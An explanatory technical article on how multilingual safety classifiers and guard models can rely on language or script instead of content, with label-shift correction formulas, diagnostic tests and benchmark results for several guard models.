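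In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved that ignoring such differences causes a minimum amount of error. If a classifier flags the same share of texts in two groups, its error rates in those groups add up to at least the difference between their true rates of unsafe texts. In the two-language example, 90% of texts in A and 10% in B are unsafe, so the error rates must add up to at least 80 percentage points. A classifier that flags half the texts in each language, for instance, misclassifies at least 40% of the texts in each.

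This matters for attempts to remove language from a model's vectors, because if the vectors had the same distribution in both languages, the classifier would have to flag both equally often. A classifier can judge texts only by their content and still flag the languages at different rates. The content-only classifier in the example flags 74% of texts in A and 26% in B, which allows its error rate of 20% in each language to be well below the minimum for a classifier that flags both equally often.

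### What makes a correlation spurious

Whether a real difference in label rates is fair evidence depends partly on what counts as a spurious correlation. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict position that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature of the input should give any information about the label. With two labels, P(*y* | feature) should be 0.5 for every feature. Even the word "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive film review by itself, because a competent reader would check for negation or sarcasm.

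Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as selective rejection. A collector starts with balanced data and rejects a fraction *r* of the examples that combine a certain feature with one label, drawing a new example each time. The other label then makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining examples with that feature. Rejecting eight of every nine safe texts in A would produce the 90% skew in the two-language example. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the skew, but it makes small skews easier to detect. If 52% of texts in A are unsafe, the difference from an even split is too small to detect in a sample of 100, but it is four standard errors in a sample of 10,000.

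A language tag is a single feature, so under this definition any correlation between tag and label is spurious, even if it reflects a real difference like the one between German and Indonesian tweets. But Gardner and colleagues concede that a cue like "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. They object to relying on it when the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

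*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) defines an artifact more narrowly, as a correlation that appears in the training data but not in the true distribution of the task. The link between Chinese text and danger in HaloGuard's early data fits this definition, but the difference between German and Indonesian tweets does not, as long as the classifier will screen similar tweets.

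In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that correlations alone can't show whether a feature is legitimate evidence. If reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticise sushi, both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive review. But changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "delicious" to "disappointing" reverses it.

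Conversely, if writers negate half their sentences regardless of their opinion, neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" predicts the sentiment by itself, yet changing either one can reverse it. Eisenstein concludes that people have to use their knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are spurious. Correlations like the one with pizza are also less likely to last, because the next reviewers may prefer sushi but are unlikely to use "delicious" as a complaint.

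A faithful translation is the language equivalent of swapping pizza for sushi. A threat is still a threat after translation from Portuguese into Finnish, so a guard model's label shouldn't depend on the language. But if the task is to send each complaint to a team that speaks the customer's language, translation changes the correct label, and the classifier should use the language. "Gift", which means "poison" in German, resembles Eisenstein's opposite case. Even if the labels were perfectly balanced in English and German, so that language alone predicted nothing, the right label for that word would still depend on the language.

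### Correcting for changed label rates

A developer who does want to use label rates needs the rates in use, which may differ from those in training. If the classifier outputs probabilities, the developer can adjust them without retraining. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. Applied within each language *l*, it multiplies the predicted probability of each label by that label's new rate divided by its training rate:

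P_new(*y* | **x**, *l*) = P_train(*y* | **x**, *l*) × [P_new(*y* | *l*) / P_train(*y* | *l*)] / *Z*

Here **x** is the text and *Z* is the sum of these products over all the labels, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the content of a text in A is four times as probable for an unsafe text as for a safe one. Unsafe texts in A outnumber safe ones 9 to 1 in the training data, so the odds are 36 to 1 and the model gives a 97.3% probability of "unsafe". If the two labels are equally common in use, the product for "unsafe" is 0.973 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.541, and the product for "safe" is 0.027 × 0.5/0.1 = 0.135. Dividing 0.541 by the sum of the two products gives a corrected probability of 80% for "unsafe".

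Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, express the correction in odds, which makes it easier to calculate by hand. Dividing odds of 36 to 1 by the training odds of 9 to 1 gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If the new odds are 1 to 9, dividing by 9 again gives 4 to 9, or 31%.

| Unsafe to safe texts in A, in use | Content points to "unsafe" | Content points to "safe" |
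|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1, as in training | 97% | 69% |
| 1 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 to 9 | 31% | 3% |

The correction assumes that only the proportions of the labels change, while the kinds of text under each label stay the same. This could easily be false in the two-language example. Most of the A texts came from abuse reports, so the safe ones may be heated arguments, whereas safe texts in everyday use may be about recipes or football.

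Flores and colleagues explain that the assumption suits cases where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Eisenstein notes that the direction of causation is debatable for text. A writer may intend a threat, but an annotator reads the message and chooses the label. If the label follows from the text and only the mix of texts changes, the original probabilities remain right and the correction makes them worse.

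The original probabilities must also match how often the labels occur, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident. If the model had given the example text 99.9% instead of 97.3%, correcting for odds of 1 to 9 would give 92.5% instead of 31%. The developer has to check the original probabilities separately in each language. One toxicity classifier tested in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* typically gave a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese to harmless texts that resembled hate.

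The correction can't restore content that the model didn't use. If a model gives every text in A a 90% probability of "unsafe", correcting for equal rates changes each of those probabilities to 50%.

Finally, the developer has to know the new rates. Sipka and colleagues describe how to estimate them from unlabelled texts. Let *t* be the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags, *f* the share of safe texts it flags, and *q* the share of all texts it flags in use. The new rate of unsafe texts is (*q* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). If the content-only classifier, with *t* = 80% and *f* = 20%, flags 26% of texts in A, then 10% of them are unsafe. But a classifier that flags everything in A has *t* = *f* = 100%, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. If a classifier's decisions depend only on the language, the developer can't use them to detect a change in the label rates.

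### Unreliable rates and unequal errors

The main objection to using label rates is that the rates in a training set often reflect how the data was collected. Bokaei and colleagues deliberately sampled about equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. In the data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), 35% of the prompts are harmful because the developers generated that many. In contrast, the average rate of hate in the random samples from Tonneau and colleagues was 0.7%. A model's training data alone doesn't show which differences in label rates between languages also exist in actual use.

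Real rates can also change over time or vary within a language. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses changes over time by updating the estimated rates while the classifier runs. Variation within a language is harder to address using language alone. Tonneau and colleagues found hate in 1.7% of tweets from India but 0.2% of those from Kenya, though English is the main language on Twitter in both countries.

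Even when the rates are accurate and stable, relying on them can distribute errors very unequally between languages. In the two-language example, the language rule flags every safe text in A and none in B. A classifier that also weighs content flags a text in B only if its content favours "unsafe" by more than 9 to 1, but flags a text in A unless its content favours "safe" by more than 9 to 1. The evidence required for a flag therefore differs by a factor of 81. If the 9-to-1 rates are real, the correction leaves this difference unchanged.

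Zhao and Gordon cite an earlier proof that an imperfect classifier with equal error rates across groups can't also have equally reliable flags when the true rates differ. The content-only classifier has the same error rates in both languages, but 97% of the texts it flags in A are unsafe, compared with 31% in B.

The unequal errors of real systems often have no such justification. The test texts in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* have nearly the same mix of labels in every language. The guard model PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic texts and missed 16% of the implicit hate in Arabic, compared with 61% and 0.7% in English. Another guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi written in Latin script (20%) than in any other language, but missed 77% of the hate. Judging by false alarms alone, Hindi speakers would have seemed the best served. Both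 models are meant to screen requests to AI systems, so hate speech is outside their intended task.

Such errors affect the people who speak the language. The consultancy BSR reviewed how Meta moderated content during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza. Lawfare reports that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. According to Human Rights Watch (2022), BSR found that Meta enforced its rules too heavily on Arabic content compared with Hebrew, and too lightly on Hebrew content. The Intercept (2022) quotes the review's finding that users built up "false" strikes after wrongful removals, and that these strikes affected the visibility of their posts. The causes included a missing classifier and too few staff, not a learned shortcut, but a classifier that flagged every safe text in one language could cause similar harm.

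Whether to use each language's label rates therefore depends on what the operator does with the predictions. An operator deciding how many moderators to hire for each language, or which doubtful posts to review first, needs predictions that are accurate on average, and real label rates make them more accurate. But blocking a message or penalising its writer is a judgement about one text, and what other people write in the same language is not evidence of what this person wrote.

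For such judgements, an operator can use the correction to set the same label rates for every language. A text with content odds of 4 to 1 then gets a probability of 80% in both A and B, whereas the uncorrected model would give 97% and 31%. The classifier can still use the language to interpret the word "gift". As with weighting the labels, this lowers average accuracy by ten points if the skew is real.

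## Tests that show whether a classifier reads language or content

People who hold the four views can disagree about whether the same classifier uses language, whether that does harm, and whether a fix has worked, and no single test settles all three questions.

| Test | What it mainly helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Swapping the tag, or retraining without it | Whether the classifier uses the tag, and whether removing it is enough |
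| Language-balanced and reversed test sets | Whether using language lowers accuracy, and whether a fix worked |
| The same content in several languages | Whether decisions depend on the language |
| Harmless sentences in each language | Whether writers in some languages face more false alarms |
| A language left out of training | Whether a fix helps the classifier judge content in new languages |
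| Attribution and automated search | Which words or parts of the model produce the prediction |

### Balanced and reversed test sets

A language-balanced test set has no skew, and a reversed test set has the opposite skew to the training data. In the two-language example, 90% of training texts in language A and 10% in language B are unsafe, so the reversed set has 10% in A and 90% in B.

| Classifier | Skewed set | Balanced set | Reversed set |
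|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the language | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Follows the content, with 80% reliability | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A score of 50% on the balanced set could come from a classifier that follows a language rule or from one that has learned nothing, and the score on the reversed set shows which.

Zhou and colleagues planted the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews and also in texts labelled with one of four emotions. They added it to none of the neutral texts, a third of the amused ones, two-thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. BERT scored 91.4% on test texts with this pattern, which would satisfy most developers, but only 20.3% when the pattern was reversed, which is worse than picking one of the four labels at random.

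A developer doesn't always need separate collections for these tests. Let *a*(*l*, *y*) be the classifier's accuracy on texts in language *l* whose correct label is *y*. Its accuracy on a test set with any mix of those texts is

accuracy = Σ over *l* and *y* of share(*l*, *y*) × *a*(*l*, *y*)

So the developer can measure the four accuracies in the two-language example once, then calculate the skewed, balanced and reversed scores by changing the shares. The balanced score is the plain average of the four accuracies and is halfway between the other two scores, so BERT would have scored about 56% if "honestly" had been equally common with every emotion.

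Accuracy estimates are least precise for the rare combinations. If a test set has only 50 safe texts in A and the classifier gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With ten texts, it is about 25 points. Adding translated or generated texts makes the estimate more precise, but it can introduce the new cues described earlier.

Rare combinations may also be harder to classify. If the safe texts in A are mostly heated arguments, a classifier that ignores language might get only 60% of them right and 80% of everything else. It would score 79% on the skewed set, 75% on the balanced set and 71% on the reversed set, an eight-point fall without any shortcut. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem because they could add or leave out one word in the same text. For language, the best control is a second classifier trained on balanced data, as in Jung and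 van der Plas's experiments. Both classifiers are tested on the same hard texts, so difficulty alone can't explain why one does better.

### The same content in several languages

Another way to deal with differences in difficulty is to write each test text in several languages and count how often the classifier's decision changes. The correct label stays the same across versions, so every language has the same mix of labels.

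The test also works for different written forms of one language, since script is a language cue. Bangla speakers write online in Bangla script, in Latin letters ("romanised"), or in a mixture of Bangla and other languages. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) prepared 2,049 test prompts in all three forms and ran three guard models on them.

| Guard model | Unsafe prompts flagged, Bangla script | Unsafe prompts flagged, romanised | Safe prompts flagged, Bangla script | Safe prompts flagged, romanised | Correct in all three forms |
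|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.7% | 48.2% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 44.7% |
| PolyGuard | 67.3% | 39.6% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 53.8% |
| IndicGuard | 69.7% | 37.1% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 48.6% |

Llama Guard 3's results show why the developer should count the decisions that change between forms of the same prompt. Its accuracy hardly varied, at 61.9% in Bangla script, 60.0% in mixed text and 59.1% in romanised text. But it classified all three forms correctly for only 44.7% of prompts, and romanisation made it flag about 20 times as many safe prompts.

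The measured effect also depends on which decision the developer counts. Kabir and colleagues asked six general-purpose language models to sort the same prompts into four levels, from "safe" to "severe". Romanisation turned 12.7% of Command A+'s labels from right to wrong and 0.7% from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by 12 points. Its accuracy at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones fell by 25 points. This drop was larger because the model had already given many unsafe prompts the wrong level, such as "offensive" instead of "severe", and after romanisation it labelled them "safe". Replacing one wrong level with another doesn't change four-level accuracy. For an operator who blocks everything unsafe, the relevant measure is accuracy at separating safe from unsafe prompts.

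These figures measure consistency, and a language shortcut is only one possible reason for inconsistency. A model that had learned that romanised text is usually unsafe would flag more safe prompts and more unsafe ones, as Llama Guard 3 did. But a guard that couldn't understand a prompt and fell back on a default label could do the same. PolyGuard flagged fewer unsafe prompts and more safe ones, which looks more like poor understanding. Romanised Bangla has no standard spelling, and it spells some different Bangla letters the same way. Kabir and colleagues suspect that this ambiguity leads models to misread prompts.

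The conversion can also damage the text. Kabir and colleagues produced the romanised prompts with a translation model and the mixed ones by replacing about 40% of the words with words from a translation. They did not check the results by hand, and some of the mixed prompts are ungrammatical.

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) controlled better for translation when testing Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a text is. In a sample of 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the median tweet scored 0.085 higher in German than in English translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed ten times more of the German tweets than of their translations. Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

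Translation might have softened the insults, so Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into English. The median difference in score between the originals and their translations was close to zero. They then translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher, although both were translations.

This is strong evidence that the scores depended on the language, but it doesn't explain why. Neither letters such as "ä" and "ü" nor any particular words were responsible. The same few exact scores made up more than 10% of the German results, which suggests a fault in the model and not just a learned link between German and toxicity.

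A parallel test needs both harmful and harmless texts. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 toxic English sentences into Portuguese and found that Perspective API gave 34 of them higher scores in Portuguese. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.5% of the time. But a higher score for a toxic sentence isn't necessarily a mistake, and the sample had no harmless sentences, so the result doesn't show whether Portuguese speakers face more false alarms.

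Consistent decisions don't prove that a classifier reads content. In *BanglaVeilGuard*, Hassan and Hossain (2026) put the same Bangla prompts into five written forms and checked whether the safety decision changed between them. They also tested chat models without a guard. By their automatic scoring, two of these models, BanglaLLama and TituLLM, were perfectly consistent because they answered every prompt in every form, safe or unsafe.

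A classifier can also use a different shortcut that still works when the language changes. In the test set from Kabir and colleagues, 576 of the 698 safe prompts are product complaints inserted into customer-service templates. Their small classifier, trained on similar prompts, labelled all 576 correctly in all three forms. It may have judged their content or recognised the templates.

### Harmless sentences in each language

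The developer measures false alarms by collecting several hundred harmless everyday sentences in each language and recording the share that the classifier flags. This test would have exposed the flaw in the early HaloGuard design that flagged a Chinese remark about the weather.

However, everyday sentences reveal only severe shortcuts, because their content is so clearly safe. Suppose a sentence is 100 times as probable among safe texts as among unsafe ones. In the two-language example, the probability that it is unsafe is about 8% in A (odds of 9 to 100) and 0.1% in B (odds of 1 to 900). The classifier passes the sentence in both languages, so the false-alarm rates are equal despite the large difference in probability. The developer should therefore compare the scores as well as the decisions. Nogara and colleagues compared scores for summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both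 German and English. Most scores were low, but the German ones were significantly higher.

Harmless texts that resemble harmful ones are a more sensitive test, but they must be equally difficult in each language. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts and 4.3% of harmless texts originally written in Ukrainian. This gap probably came from the choice of texts rather than a bias against Ukrainian. All the false alarms on the original Ukrainian texts were for texts that differed from a harmful message by only a small edit, and when the harmless English texts were translated into Ukrainian, the service flagged only 0.8% of them.

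The same doubt applies to regional dialects in *BanglaVeilGuard*. With the guard in place, the chat model TigerLLM-1B refused 17 of 28 harmless prompts in dialect and 10 of 30 in standard Bangla. The dialect prompts may have been harder to judge, because they came from a hate speech collection while the others came from safety benchmarks. The guard also receives the name of the written form as an input, which works like a language tag. Changing only that input would show whether it causes the refusals.

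Small samples are another problem. *SITO* recorded no English false alarms in three of its six categories of harm, but each had only 115 to 118 harmless texts. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.2%. At a rate of 3.2%, if 1% of messages were harmful, only one in five of a service's flags would be correct.

A classifier with low or equal false-alarm rates across languages can still miss harm, as the larger Qwen3Guard model did in romanised Hindi. The smaller model in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* flagged 40–50% of the harmless texts in ten languages, but its detection of implicit hate varied more between them.

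Errors in the test labels can distort such comparisons. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that correcting wrong labels in an English benchmark reduced the measured share of harmful prompts missed from 9.5% to 3.1%, and the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%. If labels are less accurate in some languages, the classifier may appear to miss more harm in those languages than it does.

### A language left out of training

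In one test, the developer removes all texts in one language from the training data, trains a new classifier on the rest and tests it on a balanced set in the removed language. The classifier can't have learned which label usually goes with that language, because it saw no texts in it during this training. If it does well, it must have learned something about the task that works across languages.

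Failure is harder to interpret, because a classifier can fail on an unfamiliar written form without having learned a shortcut. Kabir and colleagues trained versions of their small classifier on one written form at a time. The version trained on Bangla script had an F1 score of 87.2 on Bangla script and 39.4 on romanised text. The version trained on romanised text scored 80.2 on romanised text and 44.7 on Bangla script. Each version saw only one written form in training, so the form couldn't help it predict any label, and the failures came from poor transfer rather than a shortcut. Training on all three forms gave scores of 87.8 on Bangla script and 84.4 on romanised text.

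To separate the effect of skewed data from poor transfer to a new language, the developer can leave one language out and train two classifiers on the rest, one with skewed data and one with balanced data. Poor transfer should affect both, so if the classifier trained on skewed data does worse in the omitted language, the skew has probably made it worse at judging content.

Success on a language missing from the training data doesn't rule out a shortcut in the training languages. A classifier could label texts in A and B by their language but rely on content in a third language, for which it has no rule. It might also treat a new language like a similar one in the training data. If most Portuguese training texts were unsafe, for example, it might label nearly all Spanish texts "unsafe". The developer should therefore test more than one missing language and check how often the classifier predicts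 each label, as well as its accuracy.

### Tracing predictions to words and parts of the model

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction, and some also identify the parts of the model involved. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) tested this on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using a planted shortcut: one actor's name appeared only in positive film reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. Adding the name linked to the opposite label reduced accuracy from 84% to 54% on positive reviews and from 70% to 33% on negative ones.

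To find the cause, they ran the model on a review twice, once with the planted name and once with an unrelated name. They then copied the internal signals from one run into the other, one part of the model at a time, and watched how the prediction changed. Most of the direct effect came from a few of the last layers' attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another. Switching these heads off reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than 1 point.

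This is better evidence than a list of important words, because switching off the heads showed that they caused much of the error. But Eshuijs and colleagues tested the method only on English text. They also warn that it may assign importance to a full stop at the end of a sentence if the model has gathered information there. A language tag, like an actor's name, occupies one place in the text, so the method might work for tags. It would probably be less useful when nearly every word reveals the language, since no word would stand out. Jung and van der Plas did not need a single important word, because they averaged SHAP values over many neutral words in each language.

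All these methods require someone to suspect a cue first. *UNMASK*, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava that edits suspected cues out of texts, can also search for cues automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The system keeps a pattern only if it is linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. For the sentence-pair task, this reduced 625 suggested patterns to ten.

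Before editing any texts, the system takes those that contain the pattern but lack the label the pattern suggests, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often. For language, this amounts to comparing how often the classifier flags safe texts in language A and in language B. Ravuru and Srivastava use the comparison only to decide which patterns to test further, because other differences between the texts could explain the result.

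The editing stage can then distinguish shortcuts from legitimate evidence. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" were strongly linked to the label, but the classifier's probabilities hardly changed when the system replaced them with other words that expressed the same opinion. None of the 13 patterns tested on two sets of reviews counted as a shortcut. The edits are fairly reliable, since 94 of 100 accepted edits checked from the sentence-pair task preserved the correct label.

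Ravuru and Srivastava did not test *UNMASK* on multilingual data either. A program could easily check for Cyrillic letters, so the search might find a shortcut based on script. But the editing stage would have to translate a text to change its language while keeping its meaning, which would make it a parallel-content test with the same risk of translation errors.

### An order of work for a suspicious score

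Suppose a classifier scores 93% on a test set with the same skew as the two-language example. The checks that take the least work come first.

1. Count the texts with each label in each language, separately for the training and test sets. If the label shares are the same in every training language, those labels can't have taught the classifier a language shortcut. Differences between languages are then more likely to come from poor understanding or from the choice of test texts. If a combination has few or no texts, the developer needs to collect more before testing it.

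2. Calculate the language-only baseline for the test set, here 90%. A score at or below the baseline is no evidence that the classifier reads content. The score of 93% is higher, but it still allows very different classifiers. It means 70 mistakes per 1,000 texts, and 100 of those texts have the less common label for their language. If all the mistakes are among those 100, accuracy on a balanced set would be 65%. If none are, it would be 96%.

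3. Measure accuracy on a language-balanced test set, or average the accuracies for each combination of language and label. Compare the result with a classifier trained on balanced data, if there is enough data to train one.

4. If the texts have language tags, retrain without them, preferably several times. If the balanced score stays low, balance or weight the labels.

5. Compare false alarms and missed harm by language, using the threshold that will apply in practice. If there is a gap, run the same content in each language to check whether the test texts explain it. After any fix, repeat the balanced test and this comparison on texts that played no part in choosing the fix.
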